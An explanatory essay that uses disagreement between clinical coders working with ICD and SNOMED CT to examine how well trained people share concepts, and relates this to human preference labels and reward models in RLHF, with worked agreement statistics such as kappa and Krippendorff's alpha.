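# How precisely trained people share concepts: evidence from disagreement between clinical coders

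## Clinical codes, formal ontologies and reward models

Clinical coders are specialists who turn the words of medical records into standard codes. When a doctor writes "anxiety and depression" in a clinic letter, a coder decides which entries in a very large official vocabulary match those words. Hospital managers, insurers and epidemiologists then work from the codes rather than the letter.

Two coders can code the same letter independently, so comparing their codes shows fairly directly how closely trained people share a concept. Coders should be likely to agree, because they have training and written rules, and the makers of the vocabularies have tried to give every entry one meaning. Companies that train AI systems also depend on people to label text, but their labels are words like "helpful" and "safe", which are defined much less thoroughly.

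### One line of a letter in ICD

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization publishes, is a system of categories for counting. NHS England's *National Clinical Coding Standards ICD-10 5th Edition for Morbidity Coding* (2024), the rulebook for coders in English hospitals, gives the ICD's purpose as recording and comparing illness and death across places and times. A code such as F41.2 has a letter and two digits for the category and another digit for the subdivision. The last digit is often 8, for conditions that belong in the category but have no subdivision of their own, or 9, for conditions that the record describes in too little detail, so almost any diagnosis can be coded. In the United States, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, also uses the codes to process hospital claims. The American edition, ICD-10-CM, reached 74,879 codes in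 October 2026, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*.

If the letter is in the record of a patient in an English hospital, the coder picks out the lead term and its modifiers and looks them up in the classification's Alphabetical Index. The coder then checks the tentative code found there against the Tabular List, which holds the notes on each category. The phrase "anxiety depression" leads to F41.2, mixed anxiety and depressive disorder. But if the consultant has documented anxiety and depression separately, NHS England requires the coder to record two diagnoses instead of F41.2.

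One coder may read the letter's "anxiety and depression" as two diagnoses, and another as the everyday name of a single mixed condition. CISMeF's *Mixed depressive and anxiety disorder*, an entry in a French catalogue of health terms, gives the definition of the mixed category from ICD-11, the next revision: neither the anxious nor the depressive symptoms, taken separately, are severe, numerous or persistent enough to justify a diagnosis. A patient with both a full depressive episode and a full anxiety disorder therefore falls outside the mixed category.

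NHS England, however, does not allow coders to use the glossary descriptions in ICD-10 to choose mental-health codes, even when the diagnosis and the description seem to conflict. They must code what the consultant wrote, and ask the consultant when the wording is ambiguous.

American coders use a different code list for much the same phrase. AAPC, a US membership body for coders, answered a subscriber's question about "anxiety with depression" by pointing to F41.8, other specified anxiety disorders, as long as the depression is mild or not persistent. It called choosing the diagnosis code the most difficult part of the case.

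### The same line in SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary of more than 300,000 concepts, instead lets clinicians record what they found in as much detail as they need, and software groups the entries afterwards. According to the *SNOMED CT Starter Guide* from SNOMED International, the non-profit organisation that owns the vocabulary, each concept has one clinical meaning and a numerical identifier. In each language it has one fully specified name, which is supposed to be unambiguous, and any number of synonyms. Two concepts can share a synonym, so the identifier specifies one meaning but an everyday term may not. Concepts are arranged in hierarchies of "is a" relationships (bacterial pneumonia is a pneumonia), and one concept can have several parents.

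The mixed condition is concept 231504006. Nictiz's *gemengde angststoornis en depressieve-stemmingsstoornis*, an entry in a Dutch terminology browser, lists a Dutch name, an English name and the English synonym "Anxiety depression" for the concept, and always maps it to F41.2 in ICD-10. A clinician who picks the concept from a menu has therefore more or less picked the ICD code too, although in England a coder still has to validate it.

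Clinicians use it often. The Bennett Institute's *Codelist development for and anxiety disorders and depression diagnoses* counts 20,659,770 uses between August 2011 and July 2024, compared with 810 for a more precise related concept, recurrent moderate major depressive disorder co-occurrent with anxiety. Both concepts are on the NHS code lists for depression and for anxiety, so a researcher counting depressed patients and another counting anxious patients will count many of the same people.

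SNOMED CT is also, in part, a formal ontology, a set of categories related by logical axioms that a computer can reason with. Some of its concepts are fully defined. For example, software can work out that any disease with a sudden onset or short duration is an "acute disease". Other concepts are primitive, which means their logical conditions are not enough to distinguish them from similar concepts. Mixed anxiety and depressive disorder is primitive, so a person has to know what the name means to apply it.

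So far the coder has only chosen among ready-made, or pre-coordinated, concepts. SNOMED CT also has a grammar for combining concepts into a meaning that has no entry of its own, and this is post-coordination. If the letter goes on to mention that the patient's father had a heart attack, the coder, or more likely the software behind a form, can build an expression that, without its numerical identifiers, looks like this:

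```
family history of disorder :
  { associated finding = myocardial infarction,
    subject relationship context = father }
```

The concept before the colon is the starting point, and each line after it narrows one attribute to a particular value. This makes the vocabulary far more expressive, but it also lets coders record the same meaning in several ways. SNOMED International gives the example of an emergency keyhole removal of the appendix. A coder can use the ready-made concept 174041007, or take "laparoscopic appendectomy" and add a priority of "emergency". Software can compute that the two are equivalent, because the ready-made concept's definition differs from that of "laparoscopic appendectomy" only in that priority. If two coders chose different options, they would agree completely on the meaning, but a study that compared only the identifiers would count them as disagreeing.

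For any new content, SNOMED International also requires a demonstration that "multiple people understand the meaning in the same way"; one person's confidence in the meaning is not enough. Researchers can check for this shared understanding by giving several people the same text.

### How human judgments become a reward

Developers of language models need human labels because nobody has a formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that preference data serve as a proxy for one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first tune a model to follow instructions. Next they train a second model, the reward model, on human judgments so that it can score any answer. Then they train the first model to produce answers that score well.

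The judgments are mostly comparisons. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert gives the example of a rater comparing two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering and says that the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says the cause is light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks the first, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

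To get from choices to scores, developers assume a rule about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each answer a hidden strength *p*, always positive, and let the chance that a judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* be *i*'s share of the combined strength. Neural networks produce scores that can be negative, so developers write the strength as *p* = *e*^*r*, where *r* is the score:

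$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer is preferred to the rejected one. The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1 and about 1.31 when it trails by 1, and a label that contradicts the current scores produces a stronger correction than one that fits them. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and stayed in use.

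Some developers collect grades instead. A grader checks an answer against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, and adds up the points. One criterion might be that an answer about chest pain must mention when to call an ambulance. The reward model can learn to predict the grade directly, or developers can pair a high-graded answer with a low-graded one and use the formula above. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, builds pairs from rated answers in this way. The size of the gap between two answers can also be useful. Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss so that strongly preferred answers would score further ahead, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing returns.

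Raters also have written rules to follow. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that AI companies and their data vendors agree on detailed instructions, which outsiders normally don't see. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, with pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless, were an early exception. However long the instructions are, everything the rater weighed, including tone and length, ends up in one number.

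### Noise, ambiguity and systematic disagreement

Clinical coders have training, written rules and an explicit vocabulary, yet they still choose different codes for the same words. Raters judging vaguer qualities such as "helpful" or "safe" may well disagree more, but this does not follow automatically. A coder has tens of thousands of codes to choose from, while a rater often has only two answers, so two raters who guess will agree half the time. And raters can reject a plainly bad answer without a precise concept of helpfulness. The kind of disagreement also matters, because people can fail to match for reasons that call for quite different remedies.

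Sometimes two people disagree because one of them has made a slip. A coder skims "former smoker", sees only "smoker" and enters F17.1, the code that NHS England requires when a record shows that the patient smokes. In AI feedback, a rater means to choose the Rayleigh-scattering answer but clicks on the other one. These slips are label noise, meaning labels that the rater would correct on a careful second look under the same instructions. Checking reduces label noise, and if the slips are independent and fairly rare, a majority vote among several raters will usually correct them.

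Two coders can disagree about "anxiety and depression" without either making a mistake, because using one code and using two are both defensible. Concept ambiguity occurs when the text, category and instructions together leave more than one label open, as they do here. Rereading the line more carefully will not resolve it, but calling the consultant may, because the call brings new information. A pair of answers from Lambert could serve as the AI counterpart. One is just "Paris", and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. His imaginary annotator chooses the longer answer, but a rater told to choose the more helpful one could pick the shorter without making a mistake. Hiring more raters for such a pair gives a better estimate of how opinion splits, but does not reveal a single right answer.

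Systematic disagreement comes from stable differences between raters' standards, and it does not average out. Coders in England and the US, for example, treat the word "likely" differently. In England, a coder who cannot get advice from the consultant codes "abdominal pain – likely appendicitis" as abdominal pain (R10.4), although a "probable" myocardial infarction is coded as an infarction. Coders of US inpatient stays follow a guideline, quoted in RACmonitor's *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*, to code a diagnosis that is still "likely" at discharge as if it were established. ICD10monitor's *When the Coding Guidelines Meet the Two Controlling Systems* stresses that the instruction is deliberate and leaves the coder no discretion. Standards also differ within the US, where outpatient coders do not follow the inpatient rule and have a separate section in CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official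 Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027*. An English coder and an American one who both applied their own rules correctly would disagree on every such inpatient record, always in the same direction, and the result of a majority vote would depend on which country had more coders.

One rater of AI responses might think that a safe reply to any question about drug doses sends the user to a doctor, while a colleague might think that such a reply is evasive. Each would give the same verdict again next month. Lambert's open questions for the field include whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether their disagreement is noise or signal.

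Local rules can turn ambiguity into systematic disagreement. NHS England allows hospitals to agree local coding policies that do not contradict a national standard. If two hospitals settled an open question in opposite ways, coders within each hospital would agree more often, but the difference between the hospitals would become permanent. The same may happen when an AI company writes its own rule for its raters.

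A single preference label does not show why raters disagree. If seven raters out of ten choose answer A over answer B, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their labels gives A a reward about 0.85 higher than B's. The difference is the same whether three raters clicked on the wrong answer, all ten found the pair a close call, or three understand "safe" differently from the rest.

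## How agreement between coders is measured

The simplest way to compare coders is to count how often they match. Raw agreement is the share of items to which they give the same label. If two coders match on *m* items out of *N*, it is

$$p_o = \frac{m}{N}$$

With more than two coders, the agreement rate depends on how many of them must match. For *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts* (2007), Andrews, Richesson and Krischer had three companies code the same questions. Osborne, Neu and colleagues (2018) report in *CUILESS2016* that all three companies chose the same core concept for 33% of the questions, while the two most similar companies matched on 44%.

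Raw agreement also includes the matches that people would make by guessing, which are common when there are only two answers.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa removes the matches that two coders would make by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here *p*₁*c* is the share of items to which the first coder gave label *c*, and *p*₂*c* is the second coder's share. Multiplying the two shares for each label and adding the products gives the expected agreement, *p*ₑ. Kappa is 1 when the coders always match, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often than that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong.

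A Swedish study shows how large the correction can be. The two coders in Vikström, Skånér and colleagues (2007), *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, looked for SNOMED CT concepts to match 972 disease categories. Each coder also rated how well every match captured the category's meaning, and they gave the same rating 89% of the time. Vikström and colleagues published each coder's totals, which are enough to work out the expected agreement:

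| Rating | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Product of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept found | 16 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Partly concordant | 127 | 114 | 0.0153 |
| Completely concordant | 829 | 854 | 0.7493 |
| Total | 972 | 972 | 0.765 |

$$\kappa = \frac{0.89 - 0.765}{1 - 0.765} \approx 0.53$$

The published kappa is 0.49. Rounding in the 89% explains only part of the difference from the calculated value, since any figure from 88.5% to 89.5% gives a kappa between 0.51 and 0.55. Vikström and colleagues may have left out the categories for which a coder found no concept. Excluding these gives an expected agreement of about 0.78 and a kappa of about 0.50, and rounding could explain the remaining difference. Either way, 89% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.5 because both coders rated well over 80% of matches as complete, so they would often have agreed by chance.

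Correcting for chance agreement makes almost no difference when coders choose among 300,000 codes. Even if a single code made up a tenth of each coder's labels, it would add only 0.01 to the agreement expected by chance. Osborne and colleagues had two annotators link phrases in hospital notes to SNOMED CT codes. They reported the exact agreement of 52.4% without a correction because they reasoned that kappa would be about the same.

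When there are only two possible answers, raters agree more often by chance, so kappa is further below the raw agreement rate. Suppose two raters compare pairs of AI answers and each prefers the first answer half the time. If they agree on 78% of pairs, kappa is 0.56, and if they agree on 63%, it is 0.26. For the same rate of agreement, kappa is even lower when one label is much more common than the other. If the raters instead mark answers as safe or unsafe, and each marks 85% as safe, 78% agreement gives a kappa of 0.14. So 78% agreement on SNOMED CT codes is much stronger evidence of a shared concept than 78% agreement on which of two answers is better.

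Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often the coders use each code across the whole set of items. If two coders narrow a phrase down to the same two plausible concepts and then guess, they will match half the time, and kappa will remove almost none of that agreement.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly every item belongs under one label. In *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, experts checked health websites against a quality code. On one criterion, their raw agreement was 79.63%, but a version of kappa for several raters was −0.113. The study concluded that kappa was the wrong statistic for that criterion.

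A related problem arises when coders list every code that applies to a record. Tens of thousands of codes apply to no part of it, and counting each joint omission as a match would push raw agreement close to 100%. Researchers often use the F-measure instead, which leaves the joint omissions out. If both coders select a code *a* times, and only one of them does so *b* or *c* times, it is

$$F = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

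*F-measure* (Evans, 2025) gives an example in which *a* = 227, *b* = 31 and *c* = 50, so F is 0.849. With 192 joint omissions, kappa is 0.675, and it rises towards F as that number grows.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement and works for any number of coders, including when some of them have skipped items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

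The observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, is the average difference between labels that coders gave to the same item. The expected disagreement, *D*ₑ, is the average difference between labels paired at random from the whole set. To compute them, researchers choose a function δ(*c*, *k*) for how different labels *c* and *k* are:

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \sum_{c \neq k} \frac{n_{uc}\,n_{uk}}{m_u - 1}\,\delta(c,k), \qquad D_e = \sum_{c \neq k} \frac{n_c\,n_k}{n(n-1)}\,\delta(c,k)$$

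Item *u* has *m*ᵤ labels, of which *n*ᵤ*c* are label *c*. Items with at least two labels have *n* labels in total, of which *n*c are *c*. For plain categories, δ is 1 whenever two labels differ, and with only two possible labels the formulas reduce to the ones *RedactionBench* (2026) uses to compare people marking sensitive text. If two raters label 100 pairs of answers, agree on 78 and use the two labels equally often, *D*ₒ is 0.22, *D*ₑ is about 0.50 and alpha is 0.56, the same as kappa. Alpha can also handle ordered ratings and numbers, where δ can grow with the gap between the two values, as *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) explains.

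Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.8. Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018) applied that threshold in *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* to an experiment in which alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.64, depending on what counted as the same concept. The labels given to levels of agreement are fairly arbitrary, since 0.64 falls below this threshold but would be "good" on the scale that Vikström and colleagues used for kappa.

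The intraclass correlation measures agreement on numerical grades, such as the total score an AI answer earns on a rubric. It is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between graders or random variation. If graders nearly agree on each answer's total and the totals vary widely between answers, the correlation is close to 1. If all the answers are about equally good, it can be low even when graders differ by only a point or two.

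The intraclass correlation has several versions, and the choice matters when graders have different standards. If one grader always awards five points fewer than another, the version that measures absolute agreement is lower, but the version that measures consistency doesn't change, because the gap is the same for every answer.

### Partial credit for near misses

Exact matching treats all differences alike. If one coder chooses "erythema" and another chooses "redness" for the same phrase, their agreement score is zero, just as it would be if one chose a skin finding and the other a kidney operation.

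One remedy is to ask a clinician which differences matter. In *Representation of ophthalmology concepts by electronic systems* (Hwang, Yu and colleagues, 2006), an independent ophthalmologist decided whether the codes three physicians had chosen meant the same thing. Osborne and colleagues had their two annotators review their own disagreements, which raised agreement from 52.4% to 71.6%. This remedy depends on clinical judgment, and people reviewing their own choices may be lenient.

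Researchers can also compute the credit from SNOMED CT's hierarchy. For each phrase, Osborne and colleagues took the concepts that each annotator had chosen, added all their ancestors, and divided the number of concepts in both sets by the number in either:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{|A_i \cup B_i|}$$

The average was 78.2%. For "rightward shift", both annotators chose "midline shift of brain" but only one added "to the right", and they scored 0.64. "Erythema" and "redness" scored 0.22, although the words mean much the same. The method assumes that distance in the hierarchy tracks distance in meaning, but SNOMED CT has near-duplicates in quite different places. H also has no correction for chance, although even unrelated concepts share the top of the hierarchy.

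Semantic alpha adds that correction. In *Semantic Krippendorff's α for measuring inter-rater agreement in SNOMED CT coding studies*, Karlsson, Gøeg and colleagues (2014) replaced the usual all-or-nothing difference, δ, with a distance. They counted the "is a" steps from each concept up to their nearest common ancestor, took the larger count and squared it. "Blood pressure" and "non-invasive arterial pressure" have a difference of 4. "Blood pressure" and "blood pressure taking" have a difference of 25, because the first is something a clinician observes and the second is a procedure, so their nearest common ancestor is the top of the hierarchy.

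To test semantic alpha, Karlsson and colleagues took 490 procedure codes on which two coders had matched 72% of the time. They created two artificial second coders, one with typical novice mistakes and one with random codes, each with as many exact matches to the first coder as the real second coder had. Ordinary alpha was 0.72 in all three comparisons, which also confirms that chance agreement has little effect with so many codes to choose from. Semantic alpha was 0.89 for the two real coders, 0.84 for the novice mistakes (such as recording a kidney biopsy sample instead of the biopsy) and 0.47 for the random codes.

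The weak point of this measure is the assumption that every step is the same size. "Decreased breath sounds" and "absent breath sounds" are as far apart on it as "bone marrow finding" and "respiratory finding". Karlsson and colleagues concluded that the distance should suit what the codes will be used for.

Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, compared hierarchy distance with the opinions of a clinical panel. Codes that the panel rated higher tended to be closer to the panel's own. But 31% of the codes it found acceptable though imperfect were more than three steps away, and 20% of the few it rejected were within one step. One coder recorded "mild colitis" as "disorder of colon", which was only one step too general, but the panel judged that this lost the clinical meaning.

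Coders can also get partial credit when their sets of codes overlap. In *Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples* (2019), part of the same project as their 2018 study, Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues used a weighted alpha that gave credit based on how many codes the sets shared. This helps when one coder adds a detail that the other leaves out, but a near-synonym still counts as a complete miss.

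### From agreement to error rates

A hospital or an AI company usually cares more about how often its coders or raters are right than about how often they agree. It can estimate accuracy from agreement without a reference standard, but only by making some strong assumptions.

Suppose that every item has one correct label out of two. Two raters each choose the wrong one with probability *e*, whichever label is correct, and their errors are independent. They match when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

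$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

which gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 78% implies that each rater is wrong about 13% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%. These figures assume that the raters do better than a coin toss, because the formula has a second solution in which they are wrong 87% or 75% of the time.

SNOMED CT has so many codes that coders who make mistakes independently will seldom choose the same wrong one. If each coder is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, two coders will therefore agree about (1 − *e*)² of the time and three about (1 − *e*)³. The 33% agreement among the three companies would then mean that each was right about 69% of the time, since 0.69 cubed is about 0.33.

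A more cautious calculation assumes only that each item has one correct label. Whenever two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. That is 11% when they agree on 78% of items and 18.5% when they agree on 63%. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) credits the statistician Smyth with a lower bound of this kind. Agreement sets no useful upper bound, because two raters who always made the same mistakes would agree perfectly.

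### Where the conversion goes wrong

The three companies' results do not fit the assumptions behind the 69%. If each company were right 69% of the time, independently and on equally hard questions, each pair would have agreed on about 48% of questions, but the closest pair agreed on only 44%. With no pair above 44%, all three could have agreed on at most 29% of questions if their answers were independent and the questions equally hard.

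Uneven difficulty is one possible explanation. Suppose a fifth of the questions were so easy that every company got them right, and each company was right 55% of the time on the rest. Then all three would match on 33% of questions, each pair would match on 44%, and each company would be right on 64% overall. Items can differ this much in difficulty. Del-Pinto and colleagues found that two clinicians chose exactly the same codes for 82% of lines containing a single diagnosis or other finding, but for only 8% of lines containing several.

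Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues' 2018 study allows a more direct check because it also has a reference standard. Two coders gave identical codes to 67 of 231 text fragments, or 29%. Taking the square root of that rate as an estimate of each coder's accuracy gives about 54%, but one coder matched the reference on 39% of fragments and the other on 43%.

Part of the gap comes from fragments that were easy for both coders. Both matched the reference on 50 fragments, whereas independent coders with the same accuracy would both have matched it on about 39. The rest comes from 17 fragments where the coders agreed with each other but not with the reference. If the reference is correct, a quarter of their agreements are shared errors. Some may not be errors, though, because the two experts who wrote the reference were looking for more precise codes even where the coders agreed.

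Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when they estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without a definitive test for comparison. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that errors may be correlated because the tests work in similar ways or because all of them do worse on mild cases. For coders, the equivalents would be shared training and difficult text. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* points out that positively correlated errors make the estimated accuracy too high. With more than three tests, statisticians can check for such correlations, but most coding studies have only two or three coders.

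When there are only two labels, shared errors can hide most of the mistakes. Suppose that 10% of AI answers contain a confident falsehood that fools every rater, and that raters make independent slips on 5% of the rest. Two raters will agree on about 91% of answers. The formula then gives an estimated error rate of 4.5%, but the true rate is 14.5%. Adding more raters would not help, because they would be fooled too.

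Ambiguity distorts the estimate in the opposite direction, because the formula counts every disagreement as a mistake. Suppose raters who never make mistakes judge a set of answer pairs, 44% of which are so close that either choice is defensible. They agree on all the clear pairs and half the close ones, which makes 78% overall. The formula again gives an error rate of 13%, although the true rate is zero. Agreement of 78% therefore can't show whether the raters were careless or many of the questions were ambiguous. Likewise, when coders disagree about whether "anxiety and depression" is one diagnosis or two, the cause could be carelessness or an ambiguous phrase.

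Checking labels directly avoids some of this. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) recommends that experts inspect a sample of labels and give a confidence interval for the share that are wrong. If they find 10 errors in 100 labels, the 95% interval is about 5.5% to 17%. If they find 100 errors in 1,000, it narrows to about 8% to 12%. The experts can still mark a defensible label as wrong if their standard differs from the rater's.

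Researchers can isolate label noise by asking annotators to review their own labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses data in which annotators explained their labels and later judged whether those explanations made sense. An annotation counts as an individual error only if the same person later rejects it. This excludes labels that the annotator stands by but a colleague would dispute, so ambiguity is not counted as carelessness. However, it also misses mistakes that people repeat, and a coder who misunderstands an abbreviation will probably misunderstand it again.

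## Experiments in which several experts coded the same text

Researchers have tested trained coders on questions from research forms, passages from medical records and single lines of diagnosis. In each experiment the coders worked on identical text, so differences between patients or records cannot explain their disagreements. The highest rate of exact agreement was 73%, and several rates were below 50%.

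### Questions from research forms

Andrews, Richesson and Krischer sent 319 question-and-answer pairs to three companies that sell coding services. The pairs came from case report forms, which researchers use to record each patient's details. The forms belonged to 15 studies in a rare-disease network funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

The companies had to code the core concepts in each question, using either a ready-made concept or a post-coordinated expression they built themselves. They also reported how certain they were and how precise they thought their coding was. The instructions left much open to interpretation. For example, if a form asked whether the patient had ever had a seizure, one company could reasonably treat "seizure" as the core concept and another "history of seizure".

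Andrews and colleagues found no significant level of agreement, "even using a very liberal definition of agreement". They almost certainly did not mean statistical significance, because chance matches are very rare with this many codes. The companies' codes matched on a fair number of questions, but too few to make them interchangeable.

The exact number is less certain. Osborne and colleagues' 33% is the share of items for which all three companies chose the same core concept. But Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding*, gave 33% as the share for which the two most similar companies' full codings were logically equivalent. Both figures may be right, since they measure different things, or later authors may have mixed them up. Either way, all three companies probably agreed on no more than a third of the items, because three companies cannot agree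 more often than the closest two.

Six experts did better on similar material in ASSESS CT, a European project (2015–2016) that examined whether SNOMED CT should be the EU's core clinical vocabulary. Schulz (2016) reported in *Coding clinical narratives* that the experts came from five EU countries and the United States, and that each coded all 101 elements of 12 templates for structured records. They used SNOMED CT and, for comparison, a set of four other vocabularies: ICD-10, ATC for drugs, LOINC for tests and measurements, and MeSH for indexing medical literature.

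Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 with SNOMED CT and 0.47 with the alternative, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. With so many codes to choose from, alpha is close to the average agreement between pairs of experts, so the 0.61 is best compared with the 44% that Osborne and colleagues give for the two most similar companies. SNOMED CT also covered 79% of the content, against 51% for the alternative. Experts may have agreed more with SNOMED CT because it had a suitable concept more often, since those who can't find a good match have to choose among poor ones.

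### Passages from medical records

ASSESS CT also tested free text. The project collected 60 passages of 400 to 600 characters, ten in each of six languages, from documents such as discharge summaries and pathology reports. Translators then put every passage into the other five languages. For each language, two annotators (three for French) coded the same 20 passages. The annotators were doctors and final-year medical students. They did not need experience with medical vocabularies, but they received a practice text and online training.

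Annotators first marked the phrases with a clinical meaning, then looked for the smallest set of codes that expressed each phrase, and finally rated how fully the codes covered it. The guidelines had rules for some common dilemmas, such as coding both "suspected lung cancer" and "father died from lung cancer" simply as "lung cancer". Annotators could not use SNOMED CT's grammar for combining concepts, so when one code was not enough they listed several side by side. Before calculating agreement, the project team corrected obvious errors, such as code numbers that Excel had automatically increased by one.

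Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues calculated alpha in two ways. The loose version compared only the codes and gave partial credit for overlapping sets, while the strict version also included the coverage ratings. The alternative vocabulary in this study was a collection of 71 sources that excluded SNOMED CT.

| Language | SNOMED CT, loose | SNOMED CT, strict | Alternative, loose | Alternative, strict |
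|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Swedish | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Dutch | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| French | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

In English, annotators agreed with each other essentially no more when using SNOMED CT than when using the alternative. The English alternative offered about seven times as many concepts, so a larger choice of codes did not in itself make annotators disagree more. In the other three languages, annotators agreed with each other more when using the alternative, but that comparison is less fair because the Dutch and French translations of SNOMED CT were incomplete, and the Swedish one had only one term per concept, which gave annotators fewer ways to find a code.

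Schulz did not state which matching rule produced the 0.61 for forms, so his comparison of it with the strict 0.37 for English text may wrongly suggest that text is much harder to code. If the 0.61 came from the loose rule, it should be compared with the loose 0.64 for text, and text was no harder than forms.

Two studies from 2006 used eye cases. In one, Chiang and colleagues had three physicians code the cases with two SNOMED CT browsers, which are search tools for finding concepts. According to Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues, the physicians' rate of full agreement was 44% with one browser and 53% with the other.

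The companion study, *Representation of ophthalmology concepts by electronic systems*, compared five vocabularies on 242 concepts from five published case presentations. Its researchers had already divided the cases into concepts, so the three physicians did not have to decide where a phrase began or ended. When codes with the same meaning counted as matches, agreement among all three physicians ranged from 12% of the concepts in LOINC to 44% in SNOMED CT.

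Agreement differed between vocabularies largely because some lacked concepts the physicians needed. When the researchers kept only the concepts for which at least two physicians had found a complete match, full agreement ranged from 33% in LOINC to 64% in ICD-9-CM, the older American edition of the ICD. No two vocabularies differed significantly. Even with ICD-9-CM, the physicians disagreed at least partly on more than a third of the concepts that the vocabulary seemed to cover well.

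### Single lines of diagnosis

Del-Pinto and colleagues gave their coders much less to read. They took the diagnosis lists from 100 letters written in the rheumatology department of an English hospital and shuffled the lines, so that neighbouring lines seldom came from the same patient. The resulting set had 708 lines with a median length of 28 characters. Two practising rheumatologists each coded part of the set. Both coded 291 of the lines, but they did not know which lines these were.

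Under the written guideline, coders had to code only what the text stated, as specifically as possible. "Cataract surgery" gets the code for cataract because the words mention the disorder, but "eye surgery" gets no code. The guideline used "anxiety and depression" as an example and required two codes for it. Coders could also add details such as side or severity, but Del-Pinto and colleagues removed these before comparing the codes. Coders coded only diagnoses and other clinical findings, for which there were 107,465 available codes.

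The comparison gave these results, with the distance in the hierarchy averaged for lines that had several codes:

| Lines | Exact match | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| Single finding | 82% | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Multiple findings | 8% | 17% | 42% | 75% |

The gap between 82% and 8% is partly due to how Del-Pinto and colleagues sorted the lines. They sorted by the codes rather than the text, counting a line as a single finding only if both coders had given it one code. If one coder gave a line one code and the other gave it two, the codes could not match exactly, and the line went into the multiple group. This raised the first figure and lowered the second.

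The multiple group was also very small. Its four percentages correspond to 1/12, 2/12, 5/12 and 9/12, and it had about an eighth of at most 291 lines, so the 8% represents between one and three exact matches. The overall figure of 73% is safer to quote because it does not depend on the sorting.

### Why the results differ so much

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Coders | Material | What counted as agreement | Result |
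|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and colleagues | 3 companies | 319 form questions | All three chose the same core concept | 33%, according to Osborne and colleagues |
| Chiang and colleagues | 3 physicians | Eye cases | Full agreement among all three | 44% and 53% |
| *Representation of ophthalmology concepts by electronic systems* | 3 physicians | 242 concepts from eye cases | All three codes had the same meaning | 44% |
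| Schulz | 6 experts | 101 form elements | Alpha, matching rule not stated | 0.61 |
| Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues | 2 annotators | 20 English passages | Alpha, loose and strict | 0.64 and 0.37 |
| Del-Pinto and colleagues | 2 rheumatologists | Diagnosis lines | Identical codes | 73% |

The matching rule alone can account for a large part of the spread in agreement. In ASSESS CT, the two English annotators coded 20 passages. They gave identical sets of codes to only 29% of text fragments, but their alpha for the same work was 0.64 with partial credit and 0.37 with the ratings included.

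Full agreement also becomes less likely as more coders are compared. If the two rheumatologists made independent errors and all lines were equally hard, adding a third coder of the same ability would have reduced full agreement from 73% to about 62%. That is still nearly twice the figure for the three companies, so the number of coders explains only part of the difference.

Coders have more chances to differ on a line with several concepts, but this explains only a small part of the drop to 8% agreement. If coders match on each concept 82% of the time, they will match on every concept in a line about 67% of the time when it has two concepts and about 55% of the time when it has three. A line would need about 13 concepts for agreement to fall to 8%. The rest of the drop must have other causes, such as the way the lines were sorted or the difficulty of deciding how many findings a line contains.

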